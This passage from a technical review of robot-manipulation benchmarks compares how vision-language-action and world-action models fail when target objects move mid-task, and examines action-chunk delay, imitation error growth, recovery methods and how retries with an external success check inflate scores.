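| HiMem-WAM | World-action | 73.0 | 57.7 | 26.6 | −43.7 | −35.8 |
| DiT4DiT | World-action | 65.1 | 39.4 | 42.3 | −34.7 | −18.6 |
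| Light-WAM | World-action | 54.8 | 37.3 | 37.9 | −40.7 | −39.1 |
| Fast-WAM | World-action | 42.0 | 24.0 | 49.8 | −30.4 | −24.5 |

Every model does worse with the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 points on average, and the drops are too large and consistent to be chance. Conditional regression, the share of runs that a model would otherwise have completed but fails after a change, ranges from 20.8% to 56.1%. Even MolmoAct2, the most successful model after a change, fails in a fifth of these runs.

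Zhang and colleagues group target and destination moves together as geometry changes, which lower the models' scores by between 21.2 and 52.4 points. Of the eight changes tested, moving the target does the most harm to eleven of the fourteen models. The exceptions are X-VLA, which does worst with a shifted camera, and Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT, which do worst with image noise. Lighting makes little difference to most models, and an obstacle lowers their scores by between 1.8 and 8.3 points. An average over all eight changes therefore understates how badly the models handle a moved target.

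The world-action models show no clear advantage. Cosmos-Policy and HiMem-WAM were trained to predict future images, but their performance drops more than π0.5's when the target moves. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether prediction helps when everything else is equal.

### How SmolVLA's small loss hides broken runs

SmolVLA, a compact model with about 0.45 billion parameters, has the smallest average loss of all, at 11.0 points. It would look the most robust on that measure alone.

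Without a change, however, it succeeds in 2,086 of 8,000 runs, and 1,170 of those successes (56.1%) become failures when the change is added. In another 287 pairs of runs, it succeeds only with the change. The net loss is therefore 883 successes, or 11.0% of all pairs. MolmoAct2 has a larger net loss of 1,072, but from a base of 6,427 successes.

SmolVLA succeeds in only 0.4% of the cases built from LIBERO-PRO's position changes, even before any further change. Its success rate can barely fall from there, so an average drop near zero in these cases is not evidence of robustness.

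Conditional regression can exaggerate how much harder a change makes the task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran HiMem-WAM again on the benchmark's 1,000 camera cases. After the shift, 66 of its 725 successes became failures, a conditional regression of 9%, but 67 of its failures became successes, so its success rate hardly changed. Some runs are so close to failing that almost any disturbance can change the result, so a success that becomes a failure does not always mean that the change made the task harder. Counting the failures that became successes helps show whether it did.

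Zhang and colleagues do not report how many centimetres the objects move in LIBERO-MAX. They use two preset versions of each change, and success after the change can differ between them. When the target moves, Xiaomi-Robotics-0's success rate differs by 35.6 points between the two versions. The versions also start from different scenes, so the size or direction of the move may not explain the difference.

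The other gap is that the automatic checks do not show whether a robot can still finish the task after an object moves. They confirm that the object has support, stays visible and remains inside the workspace. Zhang and colleagues have not completed their human review of whether the tasks are still feasible, so some failures may come from tasks that became impossible rather than from brittle plans.

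### Does it matter that the object moves after the start?

LIBERO-MAX compares a move during the task with no move at all. To find out whether the timing of the move matters, researchers also need runs in which the object moved before the robot started. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO, has 22 kinds of change made before the start and 20 made during the task. It tests 17 models on eight tasks, two from each of LIBERO's four usual suites.

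The models lose an average of 26.5 points across all the changes made during the task, but far more when the target moves. The table gives success rates in per cent for eight of the models, averaged over the four suites. LingBot-VA is a world-action model, like Cosmos Policy and FastWAM.

| Model | No change | Target moved before start | Target moved during task | Destination moved before start | Destination moved during task |
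|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 36.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 37.9 | 13.8 | 36.7 | 27.9 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 72.5 | 49.6 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 77.9 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 64.2 | 21.7 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 29.2 |

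All seventeen models do worse when the target moves during the task than when it moves beforehand. Their average success is about 90% with no change, 39% when the target moves early and 19% when it moves late. So the unfamiliar position accounts for most of the loss, and the late timing adds to it.

This is compatible with the LIBERO-Displace result for π0.5, where timing made no visible difference. There, π0.5 failed in two thirds of runs after a 5 cm move even when the move came before the first image, which left few successful runs that a later move could turn into failures. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 still succeeds in 73% of runs after an early move, so an effect of timing is easier to detect.

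Destination moves show no such pattern. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA do much worse when the move comes late, while π0.5 does better. Timing may matter less for destinations because the robot handles the target first and can still observe the destination's new position before placing anything there. That would explain a small timing effect, but not why π0.5 improves. The early and late moves may also differ in distance or direction, because the benchmark matches them only by kind of change. This possible mismatch weakens the comparison for targets too.

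The models do worst on longer tasks. In the two LIBERO-Long tasks, twelve of the seventeen models never succeed when the target moves during the task, and π0.5 succeeds in 5% of runs. Two tasks are too few to show whether length is the cause, since one awkward grasp could produce the same result.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports an attempt to fix this weakness through training. The researchers trained π0.5 on ten recordings for each of eight tasks with changes like these, then tested it on other tasks. Success with an obstacle in the path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. When the target moved, success rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%, averaged over early and late moves. The small set of examples evidently taught the model to get around an obstacle, but not to reliably find an object that had moved.

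### Objects that keep moving

In the tests so far, the object settles in its new place, so a robot could in principle look again, correct its aim and carry on. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the object moving. An invisible platform under each object carries it by friction, so the robot can still lift it off. The object moves back and forth along straight lines, around a smooth closed curve or in zigzags, at 3, 6 or 9 cm/s. Each model is tested on five paths of each type at each speed for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, a total of 1,800 runs. In 25 of the tasks, two or three objects move independently.

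Most simulated tests stop the world while the model computes its next actions. Ren and colleagues instead measure each model's computing time $\tau$ and let the simulation run on for

$$D = \lceil \tau f_c \rceil$$

control steps, where $f_c$ is 20 steps a second and the brackets mean rounding up. π0.5 takes 60 milliseconds, or 1.2 steps, so the world advances by two steps, a tenth of a second. At 9 cm/s the object moves 0.9 cm in that time.

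The table shows success rates in per cent. FastWAM-Joint is a variant of the world-action model FastWAM.

| Model | Still | 3 cm/s | 6 cm/s | 9 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 64.8 | 57.5 | 51.2 |
| FastWAM-Joint | 98.5 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 33.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 41.0 | 37.5 | 28.7 |
| FastWAM | 97.6 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 20.7 |

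Most of the drop in success occurs at the slowest speed. Success falls by 32 to 63 points when the object moves at 3 cm/s instead of staying still, and by another 5 to 16 when the speed triples. A delay of a tenth of a second can't explain the first drop, because the object travels only 3 mm in that time. But the arm takes much longer to reach it, and in two seconds an object at 3 cm/s travels 6 cm, which can take it out of the gripper's reach and away from the positions in the training recordings. Ren and colleagues did not separate these causes.

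The scores may be too high, because Ren and colleagues report each model's results using the number of actions between new plans that worked best on the test runs themselves.

They also trained models on recordings of moving objects, which worked better than training on moved targets did in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. To make the recordings, they replayed successful demonstrations and shifted the arm's path by as much as the object had moved. Training on a mix of moving and still objects raised π0.5's score from 57.8% to 69.3%.

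FastWAM-Joint, which normally receives input from a single moment, gained 8.8 points after training on recordings of moving objects. A version that also received five video frames and the robot's previous sixteen actions gained 21.7 points, from 45.4% to 67.1%. A single image does not show which way an object is moving, so the extra history plausibly made the recordings more useful. The test used the same tasks, paths and speeds as the training, with the objects at different points along the paths, so the gains may not carry over to new kinds of motion.

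In 2026, Xie and colleagues designed DynamicVLA, a model for handling moving objects, which has its own simulated benchmark, DOM. According to Ren and colleagues, DOM's simulation also keeps running while a model computes, and the benchmark tests interaction, perception and generalisation along nine dimensions. The system around DynamicVLA computes continuously to reduce the delay and times its actions to allow for it. Ren and colleagues caution against comparing scores across such systems, because their training data and execution methods differ.

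### How far the results can be compared

π0.5 is in all four LIBERO tests, which makes it the best available guide to how they relate.

| Benchmark | What moves, and how | π0.5 without the move | π0.5 with the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Displace | Target jumps once, by 2, 5 or 10 cm | 93% | 84%, 38%, 11% |
| LIBERO-MAX | Target moves once, when the hand is near | – | 34.6 points lower |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0 | Target moves once, during the task | 93% | 50% |
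| LIBERO-Dynamic | One or more objects move continuously, at 3, 6 or 9 cm/s | 97% | 65%, 58%, 51% |

Across the tests, current models often fail when a target moves, and scores on still scenes poorly predict which models will succeed. OpenVLA-OFT scores higher than π0.5 in the undisturbed runs of LIBERO-Pro2.0, but succeeds about a tenth as often once the target moves. FastWAM-Joint has a similarly small lead over π0.5 with still objects in LIBERO-Dynamic, but falls well behind it when the objects move, at every speed tested.

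These studies do not establish a common distance at which models fail. Only LIBERO-Displace varies the distance, and for VLAs it does so on only three tasks, all of which involve putting groceries in a basket. The main texts of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* and *LIBERO-MAX* give no distances for their moves, and in LIBERO-Dynamic the distance depends on when the arm arrives. The drop between 2 and 5 cm is well supported for grasping small objects with this gripper, but a wide bowl picked up by the rim, or a drawer handle, could have a quite different margin.

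## Why do new camera images often fail to correct the motion?

Zhang and colleagues report that about 88% to 97% of LIBERO-MAX runs, depending on the model, reach the mid-run change and give the model at least one new image afterwards, but many of these runs still fail.

There are several possible reasons. The arm may still be carrying out actions chosen before the object moved. Training may never have paired the arm's current pose with the object's new position. Small errors may have carried the arm into poses that no demonstration covers. In a system where a planner calls separate skills, the plan may be right but use the object's old position. These causes can act together, but each suggests a different remedy, so trying a remedy gives some idea of how much its cause matters.

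### Old actions in the queue

Suppose a model outputs chunks of 16 actions, and the arm carries out all 16 at 20 actions a second before the model processes another image. If the bowl slides just after the fourth action, the remaining 12 take 0.6 seconds, and the model might need another 0.08 seconds to compute new ones. The slide can't affect the commands for those 0.68 seconds, during which an arm moving at 10 cm/s travels almost 7 cm.

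A change can come at any point in a chunk. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, estimate the average delay as

$$\bar{T}_{\text{react}} = T_{\text{update}} + \frac{R}{2}\,\Delta t$$

where $T_{\text{update}}$ is the time needed to compute an update, $R$ is the number of actions between updates and $\Delta t$ is the time per action. They measured 80 milliseconds of computing for GR00T, which carries out 16 actions per chunk. At 20 actions a second, the average delay is 80 + 8 × 50 = 480 milliseconds. Looking before every action would reduce it to 105.

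A half-second delay matters a great deal if the object keeps moving or the gripper is about to close. It should matter less after a single nudge, because a LIBERO run at this rate can last 11 to 26 seconds, depending on the suite, so the arm usually has time to correct its aim once the new image arrives. The delay is also shorter in LIBERO-MAX than in the example. The six models with detailed records carried out an average of 2.0 to 7.5 old actions after the change, depending on the model.

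To test the effect of delay, Zhang and colleagues varied how often four models received a new camera image, using 800 of the benchmark's pairs of runs. X-VLA, GR00T N1.7 and Fast-WAM received one every 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 actions. π0.5 received one every 2, 4 or 8 actions, because its chunks have only ten. At all 18 settings, success was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with the change than without it.

More frequent images did not reliably raise the absolute success rate after a change. X-VLA succeeded 10.8% of the time with a new image every 2 actions and 39.2% with one every 16. π0.5 also did better with less frequent images, while GR00T N1.7 did best with an image every 12 actions and Fast-WAM with one every 8.

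The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of delay. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, the researchers shortened the predicted chunk along with the interval, which changes the model's output as well as its timing. The figures also combine all eight kinds of change, so they don't show how the gap changes when only the target moves. And the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded in about 64% of runs with short intervals and fewer than 49% with long ones, though nobody moved the objects in that test. The best interval evidently depends on the model and the task.

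LIBERO-MAX's camera shifts give more direct evidence that the queue isn't the whole explanation. LIBERO-MAX tested three models with no shift, with a shift before the start, and with the same shift partway through. In 84 cases, a model succeeded in the first two conditions but failed in the third. The model received a new image after the shift in all 84, and in 13 no old actions remained in the queue. It had succeeded when the new view was there from the start, so the view alone did not make the task impossible. Some of the 13 may be borderline runs of the kind discussed earlier. But besides leftover actions, the obvious difference between the early and late shifts is the arm's pose when the new view appeared.

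### Combinations missing from the training data

A typical demonstration starts with the arm in its home pose, so across many demonstrations that pose appears with the bowl on the left, in the middle and on the right. Halfway through a reach, however, an arm extended to the left appears only with a bowl on the left. If someone slides the bowl to the right at that moment, the new image shows an arm pose and a bowl position that each appeared in training, but never together.

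To measure the effect, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, define a response gain. Let $F(S, x)$ be the grasp point in the model's plan when the robot is in pose $S$ and the object is at $x$. Move the object a distance $\lambda$ in direction $u$, a vector of length one, and ask for a new plan. The gain is

$$G(S) = \frac{u^{\top}\big[F(S,\,x+\lambda u) - F(S,\,x)\big]}{\lambda}$$

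A gain of 1 means the planned grasp moves as far as the object does, and a gain of 0 means it doesn't move. If an object moves 5 cm and the gain is 0.885, the planned grasp shifts 4.4 cm in that direction and falls 0.6 cm short. At a gain of 0.063, it shifts only 0.3 cm and falls 4.7 cm short. The 2.5 cm of clearance on each side of the carton in the earlier example would be enough for the 0.6 cm error but not the 4.7 cm one.

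Park and colleagues tested two world-action models in simulation, FastWAM, and ImageWAM, which builds on image editing. The task was to grasp a roller with two arms. The researchers let the arms execute part of a plan, moved the roller to one of 63 grid positions 6 cm apart, and had the model generate a new plan from the arms' current pose. They repeated this with the arms stopped at several stages, running each model 189 times per stage.

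| Actions already executed | FastWAM gain | FastWAM success (%) | ImageWAM gain | ImageWAM success (%) | ImageWAM's shortfall for a 5 cm move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 95.77 | 0.885 | 98.41 | 0.6 cm |
| 8 | 0.806 | 84.13 | 0.817 | 94.18 | 0.9 cm |
| 16 | 0.636 | 67.20 | 0.722 | 78.31 | 1.4 cm |
| 32 | 0.225 | 30.16 | 0.274 | 36.51 | 3.6 cm |
| 48 | 0.078 | 19.58 | 0.063 | 18.52 | 4.7 cm |

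The last column is calculated from the gain. It assumes that a plan responds to a 5 cm move in the same proportion as to the tested moves, which were all at least 6 cm.

Both models nearly stop responding to the roller's position after 48 actions. The measurements cover only positions where the model had succeeded in all three runs with a still roller, so the arms' reach doesn't explain the weak response. The response becomes too small before its direction becomes wrong. After 32 actions, FastWAM's planned grasp still shifts in almost exactly the right direction, but by less than a quarter of the distance needed. Park and colleagues call this loss of response target-response collapse.

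In the runs that produced the success figures, the model received one real image after the move and then continued from its own predicted images. A separate test suggests that more real images wouldn't have helped much. With a roller that kept moving, FastWAM succeeded in 10% of runs when it received a new image every 24 actions and in 13% when it received one every 8, even though the simulation didn't count the extra computing time.

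A second task, in which each arm picks up a bottle, used smaller shifts of at most 6 cm sideways and 3 cm forward or back. After 24 actions, before either gripper had touched a bottle, success had already fallen from 100% to 66.7% for FastWAM and 72.9% for ImageWAM, so contact did not cause this drop.

The link to the training data is an inference from how the demonstrations are built, because Park and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal activity or retrain the networks on the missing combinations. The inference fits π0.5's improvement on LIBERO-Dynamic after training on recordings of moving objects, which contain many such combinations.

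### Planning from a familiar pose

If an unfamiliar combination is the problem, the same model should do better when its input shows a familiar one. Park and colleagues built a controller, Dynamic Predictive Planning, that does this without retraining the model:

1. The model predicts a complete motion from the starting scene, which gives an estimate of when the gripper will close.
2. A tracking program measures the object's motion over a few images and computes where the object will be at that time.
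3. Image-editing software takes the opening image, with the arms in their starting pose, and places the object at that future position.
4. The model plans a grasp from the edited image.
5. A conventional motion program connects the arms' real pose to a suitable point on the new plan.

The arms keep moving while this happens, and a later step refines the rest of the plan using the arms' actual pose. With FastWAM, the complete controller succeeded in 83.33% of 300 runs with a moving roller. Success fell to 51.67% when the researchers replaced the familiar starting pose with the current pose and changed nothing else.

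The familiar pose accounts for about 32 points of the improvement over FastWAM's usual 10%. The version without it still reaches about 52% by predicting the roller's future position and acting on that prediction.

Another comparison suggests that much of the original motion remains usable after the object moves, and that the grasp often needs little change if it is shifted to the right place. In 192 runs of a pick-and-place task with a moving object and a moving destination, shifting the path of the model's first plan toward the predicted positions succeeded 69.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the full controller and 33.3% for ordinary FastWAM.

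The method applies to fewer situations than one might assume from these figures. In the test scenes, objects stay within regions where the models can already perform the task, and the basic controller assumes that objects move steadily in a straight line. If an object moved unpredictably, the edited image would be wrong.

### Errors that grow during imitation

The third cause is that the model's own errors compound, even without an outside disturbance. A model trained by imitation makes a small mistake, which puts the arm in a state slightly different from those in the demonstrations. The next prediction is then worse, and the arm drifts farther from the demonstrations.

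Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, $\pi^{*}$ is the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ is the imitator. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the average chance, across the states the expert visits, that the imitator picks a different action from the expert.

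The square comes from the worst case, in which the imitator never recovers. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most about $t\varepsilon$, and every step after a mistake may have a loss of 1. The sum of these chances over $T$ steps grows with $T^2$.

For a run of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra wrong steps. If mistakes are independent and permanent, the expected number is 4.9. For 200 steps, the bound rises to 40 and the expected number to 18.8, so doubling the length roughly quadruples both. If the robot instead recovered one step after each mistake, the expected number would be only 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

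This reasoning applies poorly to robot arms in one respect, because motor commands are continuous numbers and a model almost never reproduces the expert's command exactly. If every tiny difference counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

More recent theory measures the size of the error instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, provided that the expert and the imitator are both smooth and deterministic. The theorem does not give a growth rate for a real arm, but as a hypothetical example, an error of 0.1 mm that grows by 5% per step would reach 1.3 cm after 100 steps.

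The theorem does not cover models that depend on past states, have sharp transitions or choose among actions at random in a way that varies strongly with the state. It also does not apply when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Many VLAs output action chunks and sample their actions, so the theorem may not apply to them. A related 2025 analysis, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning for Continuous Control*, proves that chunks can prevent exponential error growth in systems that are stable without feedback.

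Long chunks may therefore slow the growth of a model's own errors but delay its response to a moved object. This trade-off could explain why some models in LIBERO-MAX did better when they used new camera images less often, though the sweep did not test that explanation.

The bound doesn't show how much growing error contributes when someone moves an object, because $\varepsilon$ is measured in the expert's states. If the bowl slides at step 50 of 100, the robot leaves those states at once, however small its errors were. In the two-bottle test, both models succeeded in every control run in which the bottles stayed still, at every stage tested, so the errors they had accumulated by then were harmless by themselves. Failures appeared when the researchers moved the bottles with the arm in the same poses. Growing error seems more likely to worsen a bad correction than to cause it.

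The standard remedy is to train on the imitator's own mistakes. In DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the imitator acts, an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited added error, the total error grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. To handle moved objects, the dataset would also need states in which the object has moved, since the imitator would not produce these by itself.

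### An old position in a correct plan

A planner with skills avoids some of these problems because its software computes a motion from coordinates instead of reproducing a demonstration. But it can still use outdated coordinates. SPARK, the planner that Grant and colleagues built, allows a fairly clean test of this cause of failure because the researchers can hold the plan fixed and change only how the robot updates positions.

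SPARK looks up each object's position when a step is due, and some steps, such as grasps, end with a check. A failed check triggers up to three levels of recovery. The robot first tries a small correction on the spot. If that fails, it backs away by 10 cm, locates the objects again and repeats the same plan. It asks the language model for a new plan only when the attempt is exhausted.

On LIBERO-Displace, the researchers compared this layered recovery with a second mechanism, scene comparison, which locates the objects during a movement and checks their positions against the stored ones. If an object has moved less than 10 cm, the software changes the arm's target while the arm is moving. If it has moved farther, the software stops the attempt. All recoveries in this experiment relied on the robot's own checks.

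The table gives successes out of 150 for sliding objects. The scripted plan is the fixed program from the previous section, which has no checks of its own when recovery is off. The language model's plans always include some checks and local retries. The scripted plan is never replaced with a new one, even when layered recovery is on.

| Plan | Recovery | 0 cm | 2 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
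| Scripted | Off | 117 | 87 | 14 | 3 |
| Scripted | Scene comparison | 105 | 82 | 43 | 8 |
| Scripted | Layered recovery | 120 | 108 | 79 | 88 |
| Scripted | Both | 123 | 101 | 84 | 90 |
| Language model | Off | 120 | 104 | 72 | 71 |
| Language model | Scene comparison | 123 | 101 | 80 | 73 |
| Language model | Layered recovery | 120 | 109 | 85 | 90 |
| Language model | Both | 123 | 109 | 99 | 107 |

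After a 10 cm move, layered recovery raises the scripted plan's successes from 3 to 88. The sequence of steps never changes, so it was still good enough in at least 85 more runs once the robot had the right position. The language model's plans gain less, rising from 71 to 90, mainly because their built-in retries already recover many missed grasps.

Even with recovery off, the program replaces any position that is more than half a second old before a move. But the slide lasts about two seconds, so the object can travel most of its 10 cm after that update. Updating the position just before each step is therefore not enough when the object moves during the step.

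Scene comparison alone helps little when an object moves 10 cm, because it can abort the attempt but nothing starts another one without layered recovery. The gripper can also hide an object that is still moving when the grasp happens. In a smaller set of runs, scene comparison detected a sudden jump after a median of 0.34 seconds, compared with 2.39 seconds for the grasp check.

In another set of runs, Grant and colleagues compared layered recovery with asking the language model for a new plan after every failure. After 10 cm moves, layered recovery succeeded in 91 of 150 runs and replanning in 72. The estimated difference is 12.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 32, so the advantage is uncertain. Layered recovery also needed fewer requests to the planner, 1.14 per run instead of 1.56. Repeating the old plan with new positions therefore did at least as well as making a new one.

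A new image does not help if the robot identifies the wrong object. In two of the ten tasks, the robot still succeeded only 0 to 2 times out of 15 after objects moved 10 cm, whichever form of recovery it used, because the vision software mistook a similar-looking object for the target.

### When a correction does harm

Reacting to a change can also do more harm than good. In the smaller set with sudden jumps, the scripted plan succeeded in 19 of 45 runs with checks and recovery after a 2 cm jump, and in 21 without them. Grant and colleagues explain that the gripper can usually tolerate a 2 cm shift, so locating the object again hurts more than it helps.

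After a 2 cm jump, the version with checks succeeded 19 times and the version without them 21 times. A gap of two runs out of 45 is too small to show by itself that the checks did harm, but the comparison with still objects is stronger evidence. When nothing moved, the version with checks led 36 to 27, so the 2 cm jump reduced its successes by 17 and the other version's by only 6. After a 5 cm jump, the version with checks led again, 23 to 1.

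The harm did not appear when objects slid by 2 cm instead of jumping, and the version with checks led 37 to 26. In the larger table, however, adding scene comparison to scripted plans slightly lowered success at 2 cm, both alone (87 to 82) and with layered recovery (108 to 101). These differences are small, but they suggest that a robot should react only when the measured move exceeds what the gripper can absorb, with some allowance for measurement error.

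That allowance may need to be large. When Grant and colleagues added a 1 cm error to the camera's assumed position, along with a small rotation, SPARK's success rate on LIBERO-PRO fell by 6 points. With a 2 cm error, it fell by 30 points. If a robot's camera had errors like these, a new image could give it a less accurate object position than the slightly outdated one it already had.

### Passing errors and lasting drift

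A new camera image corrects an error only if the system can represent what the image shows. *REAP* (Swoboda and Geffner, 2026) shows this with a planner that rearranges cylinders on a simulated table, though the planner is not a robot foundation model. A small neural network ranks the possible moves, and a motion planner checks whether the arm can carry them out. The planner divides the table into a 10-by-7 grid and records only which cylinder is in which cell, so it cannot represent a shift within a cell.

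The researchers disturbed execution in three ways and let the planner replan once from the newly observed state. The table shows the success rate among runs that needed a new plan. The ranges cover different error rates and two versions of the planner.

| Disturbance | Recovered by one new plan |
|---|---|
| The system wrongly observes some cells as full or empty | 91–100% |
| Some grasps fail | 85–100% |
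| Cylinders land off centre, with a standard deviation of 2 mm | 55–60% |
| Cylinders land off centre, with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 mm | 7–19% |

The next attempt or observation can correct a failed grasp or a misread cell. But an off-centre cylinder stays off centre, and the grid cannot record a shift of a few millimetres, so the new plan starts from the same wrong assumption as the old one and often fails in the same way. Each later placement also adds a new error, which probably lowers the recovery rate further.

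A carton that slides 10 cm also stays in its new position, but SPARK can often handle the change because it stores positions as continuous coordinates. The robot's estimate of the carton's position is then wrong only temporarily. With a steady calibration error, every new image repeats the same error, even though nothing in the scene has moved.

### Four ways to correct a learned model

VLAs and world-action models have no stored coordinates to refresh, so researchers have tried other ways to correct them. The table compares four methods, all tested in simulation. The starting models and tasks differ, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

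| Method | Main cause addressed | Test | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Feedback | Old actions in the queue | Three tasks with moving targets | 27.5 | 85.0 |
| VLA-Corrector | Old actions in the queue | 50 RoboTwin tasks | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| CoRe | Missing combinations | LIBERO-Long with displaced objects | 43.8 | 87.5 |
| B2FF | Missing combinations and growing error | LIBERO with injected failures | 56.3 | 74.0 |

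GR00T produces a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes. In VLA-Feedback, the method of Ji and colleagues, a small network performs the last pass separately for each action, using the newest image. Each update takes 2 milliseconds, so at 20 actions a second the average delay falls from 480 milliseconds to 27 milliseconds.

The large gain shows that outdated actions can hurt performance a lot when a target keeps changing course. This is consistent with LIBERO-MAX, where most changes happen once and the models were trained on still scenes. Ji and colleagues trained both versions on 60 demonstrations of each moving-target task, so the fast network had examples of how to respond to a new image. Frequent updates alone were not enough in their tests either. OpenVLA uses a new image for every action, but it averaged only about 22% on the same three tasks.

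VLA-Corrector keeps the chunk but can cut it short. A small network predicts how the camera image's internal features should change after each action. If the real change differs from the prediction for several steps in a row, the robot discards the remaining actions, and the corrector steers the next chunk back toward the expected motion. This steering also addresses unfamiliar states. Pan and colleagues got part of the benefit without a corrector, reaching 69.4% by shortening the executed chunk from 50 actions to 30, which takes about as much computing time as using the corrector. They did not deliberately move objects during the task.

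The CoRe method in *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restores familiar combinations more literally. When the internal activity of π0.5 looks unusual, CoRe goes back to a recent familiar state and simulates how the model would have continued from there. The robot then returns its arm, and any displaced objects that matter, to a state on that simulated path. CoRe therefore puts a displaced bowl back instead of adapting to its new place, which would be the wrong response if a person had moved it on purpose. Over four kinds of disturbance, π0.5 with CoRe averages 88.2% success, but this figure assumes some help with the restoration. The average is 81.9% after adjusting for how often the arm can carry out the restoration itself.

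B2FF, the method in *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), leaves the objects where they are. It works with a VLA that predicts an image of the near future and then computes actions to reach it. Before the task starts, the model generates a series of these images from the undisturbed scene. After a disturbance, such as a shifted gripper, a shifted object or an object knocked over, a selector picks one of the images as the goal, so the model doesn't have to predict a future from an unfamiliar image.

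B2FF achieved the 74.0% success rate in the table when recovery started at the moment of the disturbance, which the researchers knew because they had caused it. When B2FF had to detect the problem from the robot's joint readings, its success rate was 64.4%. More than half of the 17.7-point gain therefore came from being told when to intervene.

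## How much of a score comes from being told that an attempt failed?

B2FF recovered more often when the researchers told it that something had gone wrong. Several of the highest scores on LIBERO-PRO depend on similar help, because the robot tries again if the simulator's success predicate shows that an attempt failed. Outside a simulator, a robot gets no such signal unless someone arranges one, so these scores may not carry over.

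### What three attempts are worth

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and the external success check never makes a mistake. The robot stops as soon as the check reports a success. It therefore fails the task only if all $k$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, so its success rate is

$$S_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With three attempts, a robot that succeeds half the time scores $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5%. A robot that succeeds one time in ten scores $1-0.9^3$, or 27.1%, nearly three times its single-attempt rate. Two retries add the most, about 38 points, when the single-attempt success rate is near 42%. They add little for a robot that almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

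The score doesn't count failed attempts. Over 100 tasks at $p = 0.5$, the robot averages 87.5 successes and 87.5 failed attempts (50 + 25 + 12.5). At $p = 0.1$, it averages 27 successes and 244 failed attempts.

A robot can also decide to retry on the basis of a self-check. If the self-check catches a share $d$ of the failures and never mistakes a success for a failure, three attempts give

$$S_3 = p\,(1+q+q^2), \qquad q = d\,(1-p)$$

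When $d = 1$, this reduces to the earlier formula. When $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.5$, it gives 65.6%. Retries with a perfect check would add 37.5 points to this robot's score. The robot gains about 16 of those points using its own check, and the other 22 require the external verdict.

### When attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that a failure says nothing about the next attempt. Without that assumption, the success rate with a perfect check is

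$$S_k = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. If the same cause is still at work, $p_2$ is lower than $p_1$. SPARK, for example, uses the same object descriptions in a retry as in the first attempt, so a bottle that its vision software missed once may stay missing. A failed attempt can also change the scene. Knocking the bottle over makes the next attempt harder, while pushing a plate halfway to its goal may make it easier.

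Averaging over tasks has a similar effect, even if the attempts at each task are independent. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, for an average of 50%. Allowing three attempts raises the two rates to 99.9% and 27.1%, for an average of 63.5%, instead of the 87.5% it would reach if it succeeded 50% of the time on both tasks. MolmoAct2's results on LIBERO-PRO had this kind of split.

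### SPARK with an external check and with self-checks

Grant and colleagues made the closest direct test of how much being told that an attempt failed adds to a score. They tested two versions of their planner, SPARK, on the same 3,000 LIBERO-PRO runs. The runs cover position changes and task changes in three suites, with ten tasks for each combination of change and suite and 50 starting states per task.

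Both versions can make up to three attempts. Before each retry, the robot locates the objects again and the language model writes a new plan. The versions differ in how they decide that an attempt has failed:

- With the external check, the simulator applies the success predicate after each attempt, and the robot tries again if the task is not complete.
- With self-checks, the robot tries again if a check in its own plan fails. If the plan contains no checks, it tries again when the last grasp was empty or slipped. The simulator applies the predicate only once, at the end, to mark the run.

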